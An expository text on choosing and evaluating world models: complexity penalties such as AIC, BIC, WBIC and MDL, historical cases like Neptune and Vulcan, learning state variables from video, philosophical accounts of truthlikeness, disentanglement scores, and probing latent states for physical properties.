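When two models fit the recordings about equally well, statisticians usually prefer the simpler one. Adding an adjustable parameter never worsens a model's best fit, because the extra parameter can always fit some of the noise. Model-selection criteria correct for this by penalizing complexity as well as poor fit.

### Weighing fit against complexity

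Let L̂ be the highest likelihood a model reaches on the data, k the number of parameters it fits, and n the number of observations. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are

AIC = 2k − 2 log L̂  and  BIC = k log n − 2 log L̂

where log is the natural logarithm and lower scores are better. Under AIC, an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1. Under BIC it has to raise it by more than ½ log n, which is about 3.5 for a thousand observations. AIC estimates how well the fitted model would predict new data from the same source, while BIC approximates how probable the data are under the model as a whole. With enough data, BIC almost always rejects a useless parameter, but AIC goes on accepting one in about 16% of datasets.

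The quantity that BIC approximates is the Bayesian evidence, also called the marginal likelihood:

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

Here D is the data, M the model and θ its parameters. The integral averages the likelihood over all the values that seemed plausible beforehand, instead of taking the best one. Suppose there is one free parameter, with a uniform prior of width W. If the likelihood has a single peak of width w (the area under the peak divided by its height), then

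p(D | M) ≈ L̂ × (w/W)

The ratio w/W, often called the Occam factor, is the penalty for the free parameter. It lowers the log evidence by log(W/w). A model that could have fit a wide range of results must spread its probability over all of them, so it assigns less to the result that occurred.

Minimum description length (MDL) reaches a similar trade-off through data compression. An outcome with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode, so a model that fits the data well encodes it in few bits. The receiver also needs the model's parameters, which take additional bits. MDL selects the model with the smallest total number of bits.

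### A gliding puck, with and without drag

Suppose a camera films a puck gliding across an air table. One model gives the puck constant speed. The other lets the speed fall as e^(−γt), as in PokeWorld, with an unknown drag coefficient γ. Before watching the film, an analyst allows γ any value from 0 to 10 per second, so the prior width is 10. The film narrows this to a width of 0.1, and the best value of γ raises the log-likelihood by 3. Including drag therefore changes the log evidence by

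3 − log(10/0.1) ≈ 3 − 4.6 = −1.6

The evidence favours the model without drag by a factor of about 5. Minimum description length (MDL) gives the same answer in bits, because including drag in the model shortens the encoding of the film by 4.3 bits, but specifying one of a hundred distinguishable values of γ takes 6.6 bits.

If the analyst has ten times as much film and the puck really does slow down, the gain in log-likelihood grows to about 30. The posterior width shrinks by a factor of √10, to 0.032, so the penalty rises only to log(10/0.032), or about 5.8. The log evidence now favours drag by about 24, or odds of tens of billions to one. The puck had the same drag in the first film, but that film contained too little information to justify the extra parameter.

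Borderline results like the first one depend heavily on the analyst's choices. If the analyst had allowed γ to range only from 0 to 1, the penalty would have been 2.3 and the model with drag would have been preferred. AIC favors drag on the first film because the improvement in fit is 3 and the AIC penalty is 1. BIC favors drag if the film counts as a hundred observations, but not if it counts as a thousand. With the longer film, these choices no longer change the result.

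### Where simplicity gives no help

All these criteria score models by how well they predict observations. If two models assign the same probabilities to every recording and take equally long to describe, the criteria can't distinguish them, however much data is collected. One such pair is a model with a one-kilogram block on a spring of stiffness 4 and a model with a two-kilogram block on a spring of stiffness 8, since both have the same ratio of stiffness to mass.

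Simplicity can sometimes decide between models that fit the data equally well. The rival account of friction and brightness in the previous section needs a decoder that undoes a rotation before drawing the picture, so it takes longer to describe than the original, at least in a vocabulary with short names for friction and brightness.

Simplicity criteria can also favour a model that omits a real physical quantity. On recordings of sliding boxes, model A, which ignores mass, fits as well as model B, which estimates it. AIC and BIC penalise model B's additional parameters and so rank model A higher. MDL does the same, because the weights that compute mass take up bits without shortening the encoding of the slides. Under Bayesian evidence, if the data do not constrain a parameter at all, its posterior is as wide as its prior, so the penalty is log 1 = 0 and the two models tie. A tie still gives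 no reason to choose model B, even though only model B predicts the fresh shoves correctly.

### When the model has hidden variables

BIC also has a problem with models that contain hidden variables. Its derivation assumes that, with enough data, the likelihood has a single peak shaped like a normal distribution. In that case, the share of prior probability on parameter settings that fit nearly as well as the best one shrinks in proportion to n^(−d/2), where n is the number of observations and d is the number of parameters. Taking the negative logarithm gives BIC's penalty of (d/2) log n.

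Watanabe (2012) points out in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* that this assumption generally fails for models with hidden variables or layers, including neural networks and hidden Markov models. Different parameter settings in such a model can produce the same distribution. For example, if the true slope is zero, a tiny network that predicts y = abx plus noise is right whenever a or b is zero. These settings form a cross instead of a point, so more of the prior lies close to a perfect fit than BIC assumes.

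Watanabe replaces d/2 with a number λ, the real log canonical threshold, which measures how fast the share of the prior that fits well shrinks. The penalty becomes λ log n, apart from smaller terms. For the network above, λ is ½ and d/2 is 1. In one of Watanabe's examples, a network with three parameters, λ is ¾ and d/2 is 3/2. In the settings that *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) covers, λ always lies between 0 and d/2. For large datasets, BIC can therefore overstate the penalty for a hidden variable but not understate it.

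This can change which model scores best. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026) compares two causal graphs at a point where they are nearly equivalent. BIC slightly favours the graph with fewer links, while Watanabe's replacement, WBIC, scores the two almost equally. WBIC is the average of the total loss over a flattened posterior, in which the log-likelihood is multiplied by 1/log n. Computing it doesn't require knowing the true distribution, but it does require sampling from a distribution over all the model's weights, which takes a lot of computation for a large network.

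Watanabe also rules out AIC and MDL for such models, and *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about AIC. BIC can still work as a selection rule in some cases where its Bayesian justification fails. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) proves that, under explicit assumptions, BIC selects the smallest of the best-fitting models in factor analysis, a method that explains correlations by a few hidden factors.

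### Neptune and Vulcan

Physicists had to judge unobserved quantities long before these formulas existed. In the 1840s, Uranus was drifting from its calculated orbit. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each calculated where an unseen planet must be to cause the drift. In September 1846, Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the area and found Neptune about one degree from the calculated position, as Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

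Le Verrier later applied the same method to Mercury. The long axis of Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than the pull of the known planets can explain. Later astronomers put the excess at 43 arcseconds per century. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed a planet, or a group of smaller bodies, between Mercury and the Sun. An amateur astronomer soon reported seeing such a planet cross the Sun's disc, and it was named Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but no orbit based on the reported sightings predicted the next one. In 1915 Albert Einstein derived the 43 arcseconds from general relativity, with no extra planet.

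Both hidden planets had an adjustable mass and orbit, so each could fit the discrepancy it was meant to explain. A separate kind of observation distinguished the two cases. Galle could see Neptune directly, and the motion of its moon gave its mass without reference to Uranus. Vulcan should have been visible during eclipses and when it crossed the Sun, but nobody could confirm a sighting.

To a first approximation, Mercury's extra motion determines only the product of Vulcan's mass and the square of its distance from the Sun, so a light planet farther out would have had the same effect as a heavy one closer in. Even in the successful calculation, Le Verrier placed Neptune about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, when the true figure is 30, and estimated its mass at about twice the true value. These errors largely offset each other, so the predicted direction was still right.

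Bayesian evidence can quantify the advantage that relativity later had over Vulcan. Suppose an astronomer thought Vulcan could produce any excess from 0 to 100 arcseconds with equal probability, and the measurement had a width of 1 arcsecond. Vulcan's Occam factor would be 1/100. Relativity predicts 43 arcseconds with no adjustable parameters, so its evidence would be about a hundred times greater. Nobody could have made this comparison in 1859, because Bayesian evidence can compare only proposed models and relativity was not yet one of them.

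### Absolute velocity and superfluous structure

Astronomers gave up Vulcan because their searches failed to find it, whereas physicists gave up absolute velocity because no search could detect it. Adding the same constant velocity to every body in the universe, as in the earlier example of the table and the robot, does not change their accelerations or the distances between them. Isaac Newton's second law concerns accelerations, and gravity depends on distances, so the new motion obeys the laws whenever the old one did.

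The general argument starts from a symmetry, which is a transformation that turns every motion the laws allow into another allowed motion. If the symmetry changes some quantity but makes no observable difference, we cannot detect that quantity. A theory without the quantity could then explain the same observations while assuming less, so we should prefer it. Philosophers of physics call the discarded quantity superfluous structure.

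The claim that the symmetry makes no observable difference needs a separate argument. In Galileo's example, passengers below deck cannot tell whether a ship is at rest or sailing smoothly, but someone on the shore can. For the difference to be unobservable, the transformation has to include everything an observer might use for comparison.

The argument also assumes that a theory without the quantity is available. Newton had a reason to keep absolute space, because water in a spinning bucket can have a curved surface even when it is at rest relative to the bucket, so rotation seems to involve more than relative motion. The modern solution is a spacetime that defines acceleration by distinguishing straight paths from curved ones, without treating any straight path as being at rest. Some philosophers conclude that a symmetry gives us a reason to look for a theory without the quantity, but that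 we should drop the quantity only once we have found one.

The film of the free-swinging block has a similar symmetry, because doubling both the mass and the stiffness leaves every frame unchanged. Absolute velocity is superfluous because no possible experiment could reveal it, but mass is not, because pushing the block with a known force would reveal it. A criterion based only on the film would treat the two quantities alike, so a modeller has to know which other measurements are possible to tell them apart.

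### Prediction and accommodation

Galle found Neptune after Le Verrier had told him where to look. William Whewell, and later Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, held that successful predictions like this support a theory more strongly than the data it was built to explain do. A theorist who already knows a result can often adjust even a false theory to match it, but such adjustment cannot explain a match with a result that was unknown at the time.

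John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes disagreed. In their view, support depends on how the theory relates to the data, and it makes no difference when someone learned the data. The Bayesian evidence fits this view, because its formula contains no dates. But it does reward prediction. For data in two parts,

log p(D₁, D₂ | M) = log p(D₁ | M) + log p(D₂ | D₁, M)

The last term measures how well the model predicts D₂ after learning from D₁. Splitting the data further turns the whole log evidence into a sum of such terms, each measuring how well the model predicts one part of the data from the parts before it. The sum is the same whatever order the data are in, so a result counts equally whether it was found before or after the theory was proposed.

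Elie Zahar and John Worrall proposed that the support a theory gets from data depends on whether the theorist used the data to build it. Astronomers had known about the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it, but he had no parameter to tune to it, so by this standard it counts fully as evidence for his theory. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober treat successful prediction as a sign that the theorist has not overfitted the data by fitting the noise along with the pattern. This sign is useful mainly when nobody can check for overfitting directly.

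That is usually the situation with a large neural network, and it is a good reason to hold back some of the recordings. But held-out clips from the same archive are the same kind of data, whereas Galle's observation of Neptune differed in kind from the record of Uranus's positions that led to it. A comparable test for a world model would cover something the archive does not show, as when researchers check whether a network trained on Kepler's orbits has learned Newton's force.

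### Estimating the number of state variables from video

The penalties and the symmetry argument both start from a list of candidate quantities. In *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) tried to find out from video, without such a list, how many quantities are needed to describe a system. Their nine systems included pendulums, a lava lamp, a fire and an air dancer (a fan-blown figure).

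Their method has two stages. The first network receives two consecutive frames, compresses them into a latent state, and predicts the next two frames. An estimator then measures the intrinsic dimension of the latent states, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. A second network compresses the latent states into that many numbers, which serve as the state variables. According to *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition* (Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson, 2024), Chen and colleagues found that a single network's reconstructions deteriorate before its latent state shrinks to the true number of variables. This rules out the simpler method, possible in theory, of shrinking one network's latent state until its predictions fail.

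In a commentary in the same journal issue, Kramer, in *Learning state variables for physical systems*, identifies the estimator as the Levina–Bickel algorithm. It uses the fact that the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows as r^d in d dimensions. Doubling the distance gives about 4 times as many neighbours on a surface and 16 times as many in four dimensions. If T_j is the distance to the jth nearest neighbour, the estimate at each point is

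d̂ = [ (1/(k−1)) Σ_{j=1}^{k−1} log(T_k/T_j) ]⁻¹

where k is now the number of neighbours used.

A double pendulum has four state variables, an angle and an angular velocity for each arm. "Columbia Engineering Roboticists Discover Alternative Physics" (Columbia Engineering, 2022) reports an estimate of 4.7. The second network therefore used four variables and made good predictions. Two of them corresponded loosely to the arms' angles, but the researchers could not match the other two to any physical quantity they tried. Restarting the program gave the same number of variables but different ones each time, as the earlier results on changes of coordinates would suggest. Kramer adds that the variables have no units, so an expert has to work out what they mean.

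*Physics-informed Discovery of State Variables in Second-Order and Hamiltonian Systems* (Chavelli, Khoo and colleagues, 2024) lists unrounded estimates of the number of state variables: 4.71 for the double pendulum, 4.89 for a swing stick and 5.34 for an elastic pendulum. The nearest whole number is 5 in all three cases, but the true values are 4, 4 and 6. The estimates are correct only when rounded to the nearest even number. Rounding this way is reasonable for mechanical systems, where every position has a matching velocity, but it relies on some prior knowledge of the physics.

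Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson reran the method with a 64-number latent state for every system and compared it with their own version, TIDE. TIDE learns the dynamics and the latent state together, penalises abrupt changes over time, and uses a different dimension estimator.

| System | True number | Original estimate | Rerun | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
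| Double pendulum | 4 | 4.71 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Swing stick | 4 | 4.89 | 3.86 | 4.26 |
| Elastic pendulum | 6 | 5.34 | 4.46 | 6.00 |
| Air dancer | unknown | 8 | 4.29 | 3.60 |
| Lava lamp | unknown | 8 | 5.05 | 4.99 |
| Fire | unknown | 24 | 10.39 | 8.01 |

TIDE's counts are close to the true number wherever there is one. A reliable count would be most useful for the last three systems, but there the original figures, as Columbia Engineering reported them, are well above the later ones, and nobody knows which are right.

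Chavelli and colleagues avoided the separate estimator. They gave the second network ten latent variables, penalised it for using them, and counted those still active after training. This method again trades fit against complexity, and it gave the correct number of variables for all five systems tested. However, they weighted fit and complexity differently for different systems, and all five answers were already known, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar systems.

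In *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, Huang, Cho and Chen (2024) added smoothness constraints so that the state variables could be used in differential equations. Fluid flow past a cylinder needed three variables, which rounding to an even number would have ruled out. They also made videos of a simulated block on a spring, with a mass of 1 kilogram and a stiffness of 80 newtons per metre in every video. This system needs only two state variables, position and velocity, because the mass and stiffness never change and the network can store their effect in its weights. Even if the mass varied between videos, only position and velocity could be estimated from two frames. With longer clips, the ratio of stiffness to mass could be added as a third variable.

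Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality*, argue that the right number depends on what one wants to predict. They compress past and future frames separately and estimate the mutual information between the two summaries, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The dimension is the smallest summary size beyond which this estimate stops rising. A cheaper version trains one oversized model and computes

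d_eff = (Σ σ_i)² / Σ σ_i²

from the singular values σ_i, which measure how strongly the two summaries vary together in each direction. Four equal values and no others give exactly 4. On the pendulum videos from Chen and colleagues, this method gave the expected 2 and 4 from as few as a hundred samples. In tests on synthetic data, it also held up under noise that pushed the Levina–Bickel estimate towards the number of recorded measurements. It still depends on the network architecture and on how one divides the data into past and future. By this definition, a box's mass adds nothing to the count if the future frames show only slides, but it adds one if the past includes a measured push and the future includes a fresh shove.

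## Counting correctly represented properties

A model can have as many variables as a system needs without having the right ones. Researchers can check the variables directly in a simulator, because it stores the true value of every hidden property. They can then count the properties that each model represents correctly and prefer the model with the higher count.

Researchers list the hidden properties, measure how well the model's latent state represents each one, set the score a property needs to count as correct, and add up the properties that reach it. The first three steps require choices that can change which model is selected.

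### Measuring each property

The usual measurement is the R² of a probe that predicts the property from the frozen latent state. If the true values are y_i with mean ȳ, and the probe's predictions are ŷ_i, then

R² = 1 − Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ)²

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the mean scores 0. Probes can mislead, as the next section explains, but suppose that these readings for two models are reliable:

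| Hidden property | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Friction | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Velocity | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Position behind a screen | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Model C has two correct properties at a threshold of either 0.9 or 0.7, while model D has none at 0.9 and three at 0.7. Averaging the R² values requires no threshold and puts model C slightly ahead, at 0.66 to 0.65. But an average lets an excellent estimate of mass make up for a poor estimate of velocity.

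R² also depends on how much the property varies in the test data. Suppose a probe's typical error is 0.1 kilograms. If the masses of the test boxes have a standard deviation of 1 kilogram, R² is 1 − 0.01/1 = 0.99. If the standard deviation is 0.12 kilograms, the same error gives an R² of 0.31. Reporting the error in kilograms would avoid this, but would require a separate tolerance for every property.

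### Scores that require separate components

With a probe, mass counts as represented wherever the information lies in the latent state. Other scores require each property to have its own component. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), common in research on independent component analysis, pairs properties with components one to one so that the total absolute correlation is as high as possible, then averages the absolute correlations over the pairs. If two independent properties have equal variance and the latent state contains them rotated by 45 degrees, every correlation is 0.71 in absolute value, so the MCC is 0.71. A linear probe can undo the rotation, so both properties still have an R² of 1.

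Disentanglement scores have a similar aim. A representation is disentangled if changing one property of the scene changes only one component. There is no agreed way to measure this, and Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) compared six scores in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores use groups of images that share one property and differ in the rest. They test whether a simple classifier can identify the shared property from the latent states. The mutual information gap (MIG) compares the two components that carry the most information about a property. A property with four equally likely values takes 2 bits to specify. If the best component carries 1.8 bits about it and the next best carries 0.3, the gap is (1.8 − 0.3)/2 = 0.75. The SAP score makes the same comparison with prediction errors. DCI Disentanglement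 measures how much each component is useful for one property rather than several, and Modularity measures whether each component depends on at most one property.

These scores do not count correct properties. A latent state in which every component tracked only position would score perfectly on Modularity while containing nothing about mass. Locatello and colleagues found that five of the six scores, all but Modularity, tended to rank models similarly, though the agreement was strong on some data sets and mild on others.

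### Popper's definition of closeness to the truth

Every world model is wrong about something, so choosing between models means comparing false accounts. Philosophers call a theory's closeness to the truth its truthlikeness, or verisimilitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), Popper was the first to seriously try to define it. He wanted to explain how science could progress through a series of theories that all turn out to be false.

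Popper's definition compares all the logical consequences of each theory. Popper calls a theory's true consequences its truth content and its false consequences its falsity content. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences, A has no false consequences that B lacks, and the two theories' consequences are not identical.

In 1974, Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under Popper's definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) sets out the proof. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of "cold, rainy, windy" seems closer to the truth than one of "cold, dry, windy".

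The rainy forecast entails the true statement "it is rainy", which the dry forecast does not entail. But it also entails the false statement "it is cold", so it entails "it is rainy and cold", which is false and does not follow from the dry forecast. The same holds for any two false theories. If one has a true consequence that the other lacks, joining it to any of the first theory's false consequences produces a false consequence that the other also lacks.

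The other half of the proof shows that a theory cannot avoid a falsehood without losing a truth. The dry forecast entails "it is dry", which is false and does not follow from the rainy forecast. The sentence "if it is cold, it is dry" is true in standard logic, because it is not cold. It follows from the dry forecast but not from the rainy one, because the rainy forecast entails "it is cold" and would then also entail "it is dry". The rainy forecast therefore lacks a true consequence that the dry forecast has.

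Counting true consequences doesn't separate better false forecasts from worse ones either. Three yes-or-no facts about the weather allow eight combinations, and each complete forecast entails 128 distinct propositions. If the forecast is false, 64 of them are true and 64 are false, whether it is wrong about one fact or all three.

Popper considered comparing theories only by their truth contents. By that measure, adding any claim, however silly, to a false theory brings it closer to the truth. For example, "there are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets".

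### Counting basic features

Tichý proposed counting only basic features, which is the same as counting hidden properties. "Cold, rainy, windy" then scores 2 out of 3, "cold, dry, windy" scores 1, and "cold, dry, still" scores 0, as one would expect.

A theory that omits a feature is harder to score, and so is a world model that doesn't estimate mass. One option is to average the number of errors over the possibilities the theory leaves open. "Cold and dry" contains two errors if we complete it with "windy" and three if we complete it with "still", for an average of 2.5. "Cold, dry, still" contains three errors, so the extra mistake makes the forecast worse.

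The philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed a different measure that averages the smallest possible number of errors with the sum over all the possibilities. That gives (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 for "cold and dry" and (3 + 3)/2 = 3 for "cold, dry, still", so the extra mistake improves the forecast's score. This result is odd, but the measure is meant to ensure that a more informative true theory always beats a less informative one. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner argue that there is no objective way to choose among such rules.

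### Miller's objection

Miller had a more serious objection to counting basic features: the result depends on which features we treat as basic. Define "minnesotan" weather as weather that is hot if and only if it is rainy, and "arizonan" weather as weather that is hot if and only if it is windy. Hot, minnesotan and arizonan together describe the weather as completely as hot, rainy and windy do, but the scores are different:

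| Forecast | Correct on hot, rainy, windy | Hot? | Minnesotan? | Arizonan? | Correct on hot, minnesotan, arizonan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy (the truth) | 3 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 2 | no | no | no | 0 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 1 | no | yes | no | 1 |
| Cold, dry, still | 0 | no | yes | yes | 2 |

The forecast with the fewest mistakes in one vocabulary has the most in the other, and logic alone does not favour either vocabulary. "Minnesotan" can be defined as a compound of "hot" and "rainy", but someone who started with the other vocabulary could define "rainy" as the compound "hot if and only if minnesotan".

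Miller found a similar reversal for numerical quantities. *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox* (Eyre, 2023) works through the example that Popper published. Two theories predict the quantities x and y, from which we define p = y − 2x and q = 2y − 3x. We can recover x and y from p and q with formulas of the same form.

| | x | y | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 1.700 |
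| Theory 2 | 0.150 | 1.225 | 0.925 | 2.000 |
| Truth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Theory 1 is closer to the truth on both x and y, while theory 2 is closer on both p and q. Fitelson (2011) states in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce’s Argument for Probabilism* that redescriptions like this can reverse many comparisons between false theories, though not necessarily all. Popper stated this general result less cautiously.

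The problem can also arise with ordinary physical quantities. Suppose a box has a mass of 2 kilograms and a velocity of 3 metres per second, so its momentum is 6. Model E estimates the mass at 2.4 and the velocity at 2.5, which implies a momentum of 6.0. Model F estimates 2.3 and 3.0, which implies 6.9. An estimate counts as correct if it is within 10% of the true value. If the list is mass and velocity, model F scores 1 and model E scores 0, but the scores are reversed if the list is mass and momentum. Both lists fully describe the box's mass and motion, and physicists use both.

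### Replies and their costs

Miller's later survey, *Thirty Years of Language Dependence*, notes that the objection has barely reduced the popularity of the definitions it targets. Defenders of these definitions have several replies.

One response is that some properties are privileged. On this view, "hot" and "rainy" mark real divisions in nature and "minnesotan" does not, and our best physical theories are the best guide to which properties are privileged. But then we cannot compare two theories until we know which properties those are. For example, learning that it is rainy shows that "cold, rainy, windy" has one mistake fewer than "cold, dry, windy", but only if "rainy" is privileged. Even our best physical theories might not settle whether velocity or momentum is privileged.

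For world models, an engineer usually writes the list of properties to count. In *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025) recommend organising latent states around physical concepts, which they say a human expert must choose for the task. This is a sensible way to build a model, but the count then partly measures agreement with the expert.

Tichý replied that the two vocabularies do not express the same claims. "Hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, rainy, windy" differ in one feature, while their supposed translations differ in three, so the translations can't describe the same pair of possibilities. If he is right, there is no contradiction. But then two research groups with different lists of properties could not say whose model was closer to the truth unless one list was better than the other, which again requires some properties to be privileged.

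A more practical reply is to weight properties by their importance for a purpose. Northcott (2013), in *Verisimilitude*, proposes that a scientific model is approximately true if it captures the strengths of the causes at work in a given situation. By this standard, model A, which ignores mass, is good for sliding boxes but poor for fresh shoves. This approach no longer gives an overall ranking of models. Northcott accepts this and argues that judgements of truthlikeness should apply only to models of specific contexts, not to general theories.

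Some measures give the same ranking under any description. Eyre's resolution of the paradox takes the uncertainty of the measurements into account. If e is the vector of differences between prediction and measurement, and C is the covariance of the measurement errors, the distance for an exact prediction is

J = eᵀC⁻¹e

Redescribing the quantities with a matrix B changes e to Be and C to BCBᵀ, and the two changes cancel in J. If x and y have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, J is 1 for theory 1 and 7.3 for theory 2, whether we calculate it from x and y or from p and q.

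We need to know the errors to use this measure. If p and q had the independent errors instead, J would be 13 for theory 1 and 0.56 for theory 2, and the ranking would reverse. An experimenter can measure the noise of a real instrument, but a simulator gives the hidden properties exactly, so there is no measurement noise to put into C. Eyre accepts that the ranking fails when predictions and observations are both exact but considers that case irrelevant to science, although it is the usual case when researchers score a model against a simulator.

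Barnes proposes another measure that redescription does not affect, based on how well a theory approximates the correct causal explanation. To apply it to a world model, we would need to know which properties explain the outcome, as well as their values.

### Rotated states and redundant lists

Miller's problem arises in practice when training recovers the hidden state only up to a rotation. Linear probes can recover the same information after the rotation, but a component-based score such as MCC can drop sharply. With four independent properties, some rotations reduce MCC to 0.5.

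Even with probes, the number of correctly represented properties can depend on which properties are listed if a model has lost part of the hidden state. Suppose the positions of a cup and a knife are independent with equal variance, and two models can each store only one number. The first stores the cup's position, so its R² is 1 for the cup and 0 for the knife. The second stores the sum of the two positions, so its R² is 0.5 for each. With a threshold of 0.9, the first model has one correct property and the second has none. If the list instead contains the sum and difference of the positions, the counts are reversed.

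The total R² is 1 for both models under both lists. In general, if the hidden variables are uncorrelated and have unit variance, rotating them does not change the total R² from linear probes. Adding up R² values is therefore safer than counting those above a threshold, although the total doesn't show which property a model has lost.

Redundant properties distort both the count and the total. If all the boxes are the same size, their masses, weights and densities are proportional, so a probe that recovers one recovers all three. Suppose one model represents only mass correctly, while another represents friction and velocity correctly. On a list of mass, friction and velocity, the second model leads 2 to 1. Adding weight and density puts the first model ahead 3 to 2.

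Researchers can correct for this by converting the list into uncorrelated variables with unit variance before adding up the R² values. Weight and density then disappear because they add no information beyond mass. The resulting total, the sum of the squared canonical correlations, is the same for any invertible linear redescription of the list, but nonlinear redescriptions, such as replacing velocity with momentum, can still change it. The conversion also makes combinations of properties count equally, whether they vary widely or barely at all.

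DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest links between variables and pixels, so in effect it uses the data to choose which properties are privileged. But those links depend on describing the image as pixels. If the same image were described by its spatial frequencies, a small object would affect nearly all the measurements, and a different set of variables might be the sparsest.

### The study of 12,000 models

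Locatello and colleagues tested whether training methods designed for disentanglement produce it, and whether good models can be identified without labels. They used variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct the image from them. They compared six methods that modify the training loss to encourage these numbers to be independent of each other. They trained each method at six strengths on seven data sets of simple images. They repeated each combination with 50 random seeds, which determine chance features of training such as the starting weights, and trained 12,600 models in total.

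On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. A good seed often let a run with a poor setting beat one with a better setting. No method was consistently best, although some might have done better with strengths other than the six the researchers fixed in advance.

The study also found that disentanglement scores had no consistent relation to reconstruction error, to the log-likelihood lower bound that the models maximise, or to two measures of how closely the latent distribution matched its target. This is direct evidence that fit can fail to identify the models that separate the true properties, at least for still images.

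Another strategy is to find a good setting on labelled data and reuse it elsewhere, but this helped mainly on the original data set. The researchers selected the setting that scored best with one seed, then compared a new run at that setting with a randomly chosen model. On the same data set and score, the selected setting did at least as well in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set and to 54.9%, not much better than chance, when the score also changed.

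Disentanglement also had no clear benefit for learning from few examples. The researchers trained classifiers to recover the true properties from the latent states, and divided their accuracy with 100 examples by their accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The ratio is an imperfect measure, since a model with accuracies of 50% and 60% gets a higher ratio than one with 70% and 90%. Locatello and colleagues caution that few of their models were well disentangled, so better-disentangled ones might show a benefit. An extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), covered more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached much the same conclusions.

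### Selection without labels and later evidence

*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) addresses how to choose a model without labels. One possible approach is to compare training runs. If several runs each recover the true variables separately, their components should match except in order, sign and scale, whereas runs that end at arbitrary rotations should have different components. Chen and colleagues' program for finding state variables in video would fail this test, because it found different variables each time they restarted it.

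Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than a check against the true values, because the runs may share a mistake. Ten copies of model A, trained on sliding boxes, could agree perfectly on position and speed while none of them represented mass. A training method that always favoured the same mixture of properties would also make the runs agree.

More recent work gives some reason to revise the negative finding about few examples. Zheng and colleagues report that separating the variables improved few-shot readout (recovering the world's state from a few labelled examples) and control tasks that require changing only a few variables. Readout probably improved because a probe can read a separated property from one component but must estimate weights for many components to read a mixed one. DSReg only rotates an existing latent state, so the comparison holds the total information fixed, unlike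 the comparisons between separately trained autoencoders. The benefit depends on starting with an encoder that has already recovered the hidden state up to a rotation, which was not guaranteed for the autoencoders in the earlier study.

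## Whether a model contains a hidden property and whether it uses it

Counting correct properties, as in the previous section, assumes the probes are reliable, but a probe can report a property the model never computed or miss one that it did. Even an accurate readout does not show whether the model's predictions depend on the property.

### How a probe works

To train a probe for mass, researchers run the frozen model on simulated episodes and save its latent state h with the true mass y. A common choice of probe is ridge regression, which fits these pairs by finding the weights w and constant b that minimise

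Σ(y_i − w·h_i − b)² + λ|w|²

The penalty λ|w|² keeps the weights small, so the probe is less likely to fit chance patterns. The researchers then calculate R² on episodes not used to fit the probe. They need to split the data by whole episode because two clips of the same box share the same mass, and a probe could get the second clip right by identifying the episode, without estimating mass. A negative R² means the probe did worse than always predicting the mean.

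A powerful probe can compute a property that the world model never computed. Suppose the latent state stores the speed of a gliding box at two times. With enough examples, a neural network probe could learn the earlier formula for calculating drag from two speeds. Its R² would be close to 1 even if the world model never computed drag. A linear probe can only approximate the formula, so a high R² from one is better evidence that the model computed drag.

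A linear probe can also miss a property that the latent state contains. Directions of 359 and 1 degrees are almost the same, so a good latent state represents them almost identically, but a linear probe trained to predict the angle would have to output very different values for them. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by predicting the sine and cosine of the angle.

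Tan and colleagues cite work by Hewitt and Liang and by Belinkov on how a probe's capacity affects its results. When they replaced their ridge probes with small neural networks, most readout scores fell. For the PokeWorld model with the most sensors, the drag score fell from 0.12 to 0.05. A more flexible probe can therefore do worse, and a low score from either kind of probe does not prove that the property is absent.

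### Controls

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels, so that each latent state is paired with the mass from a different episode. If a probe still scores well, the test is flawed. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) got an average R² of −0.056 with this control in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, as expected from a sound test.

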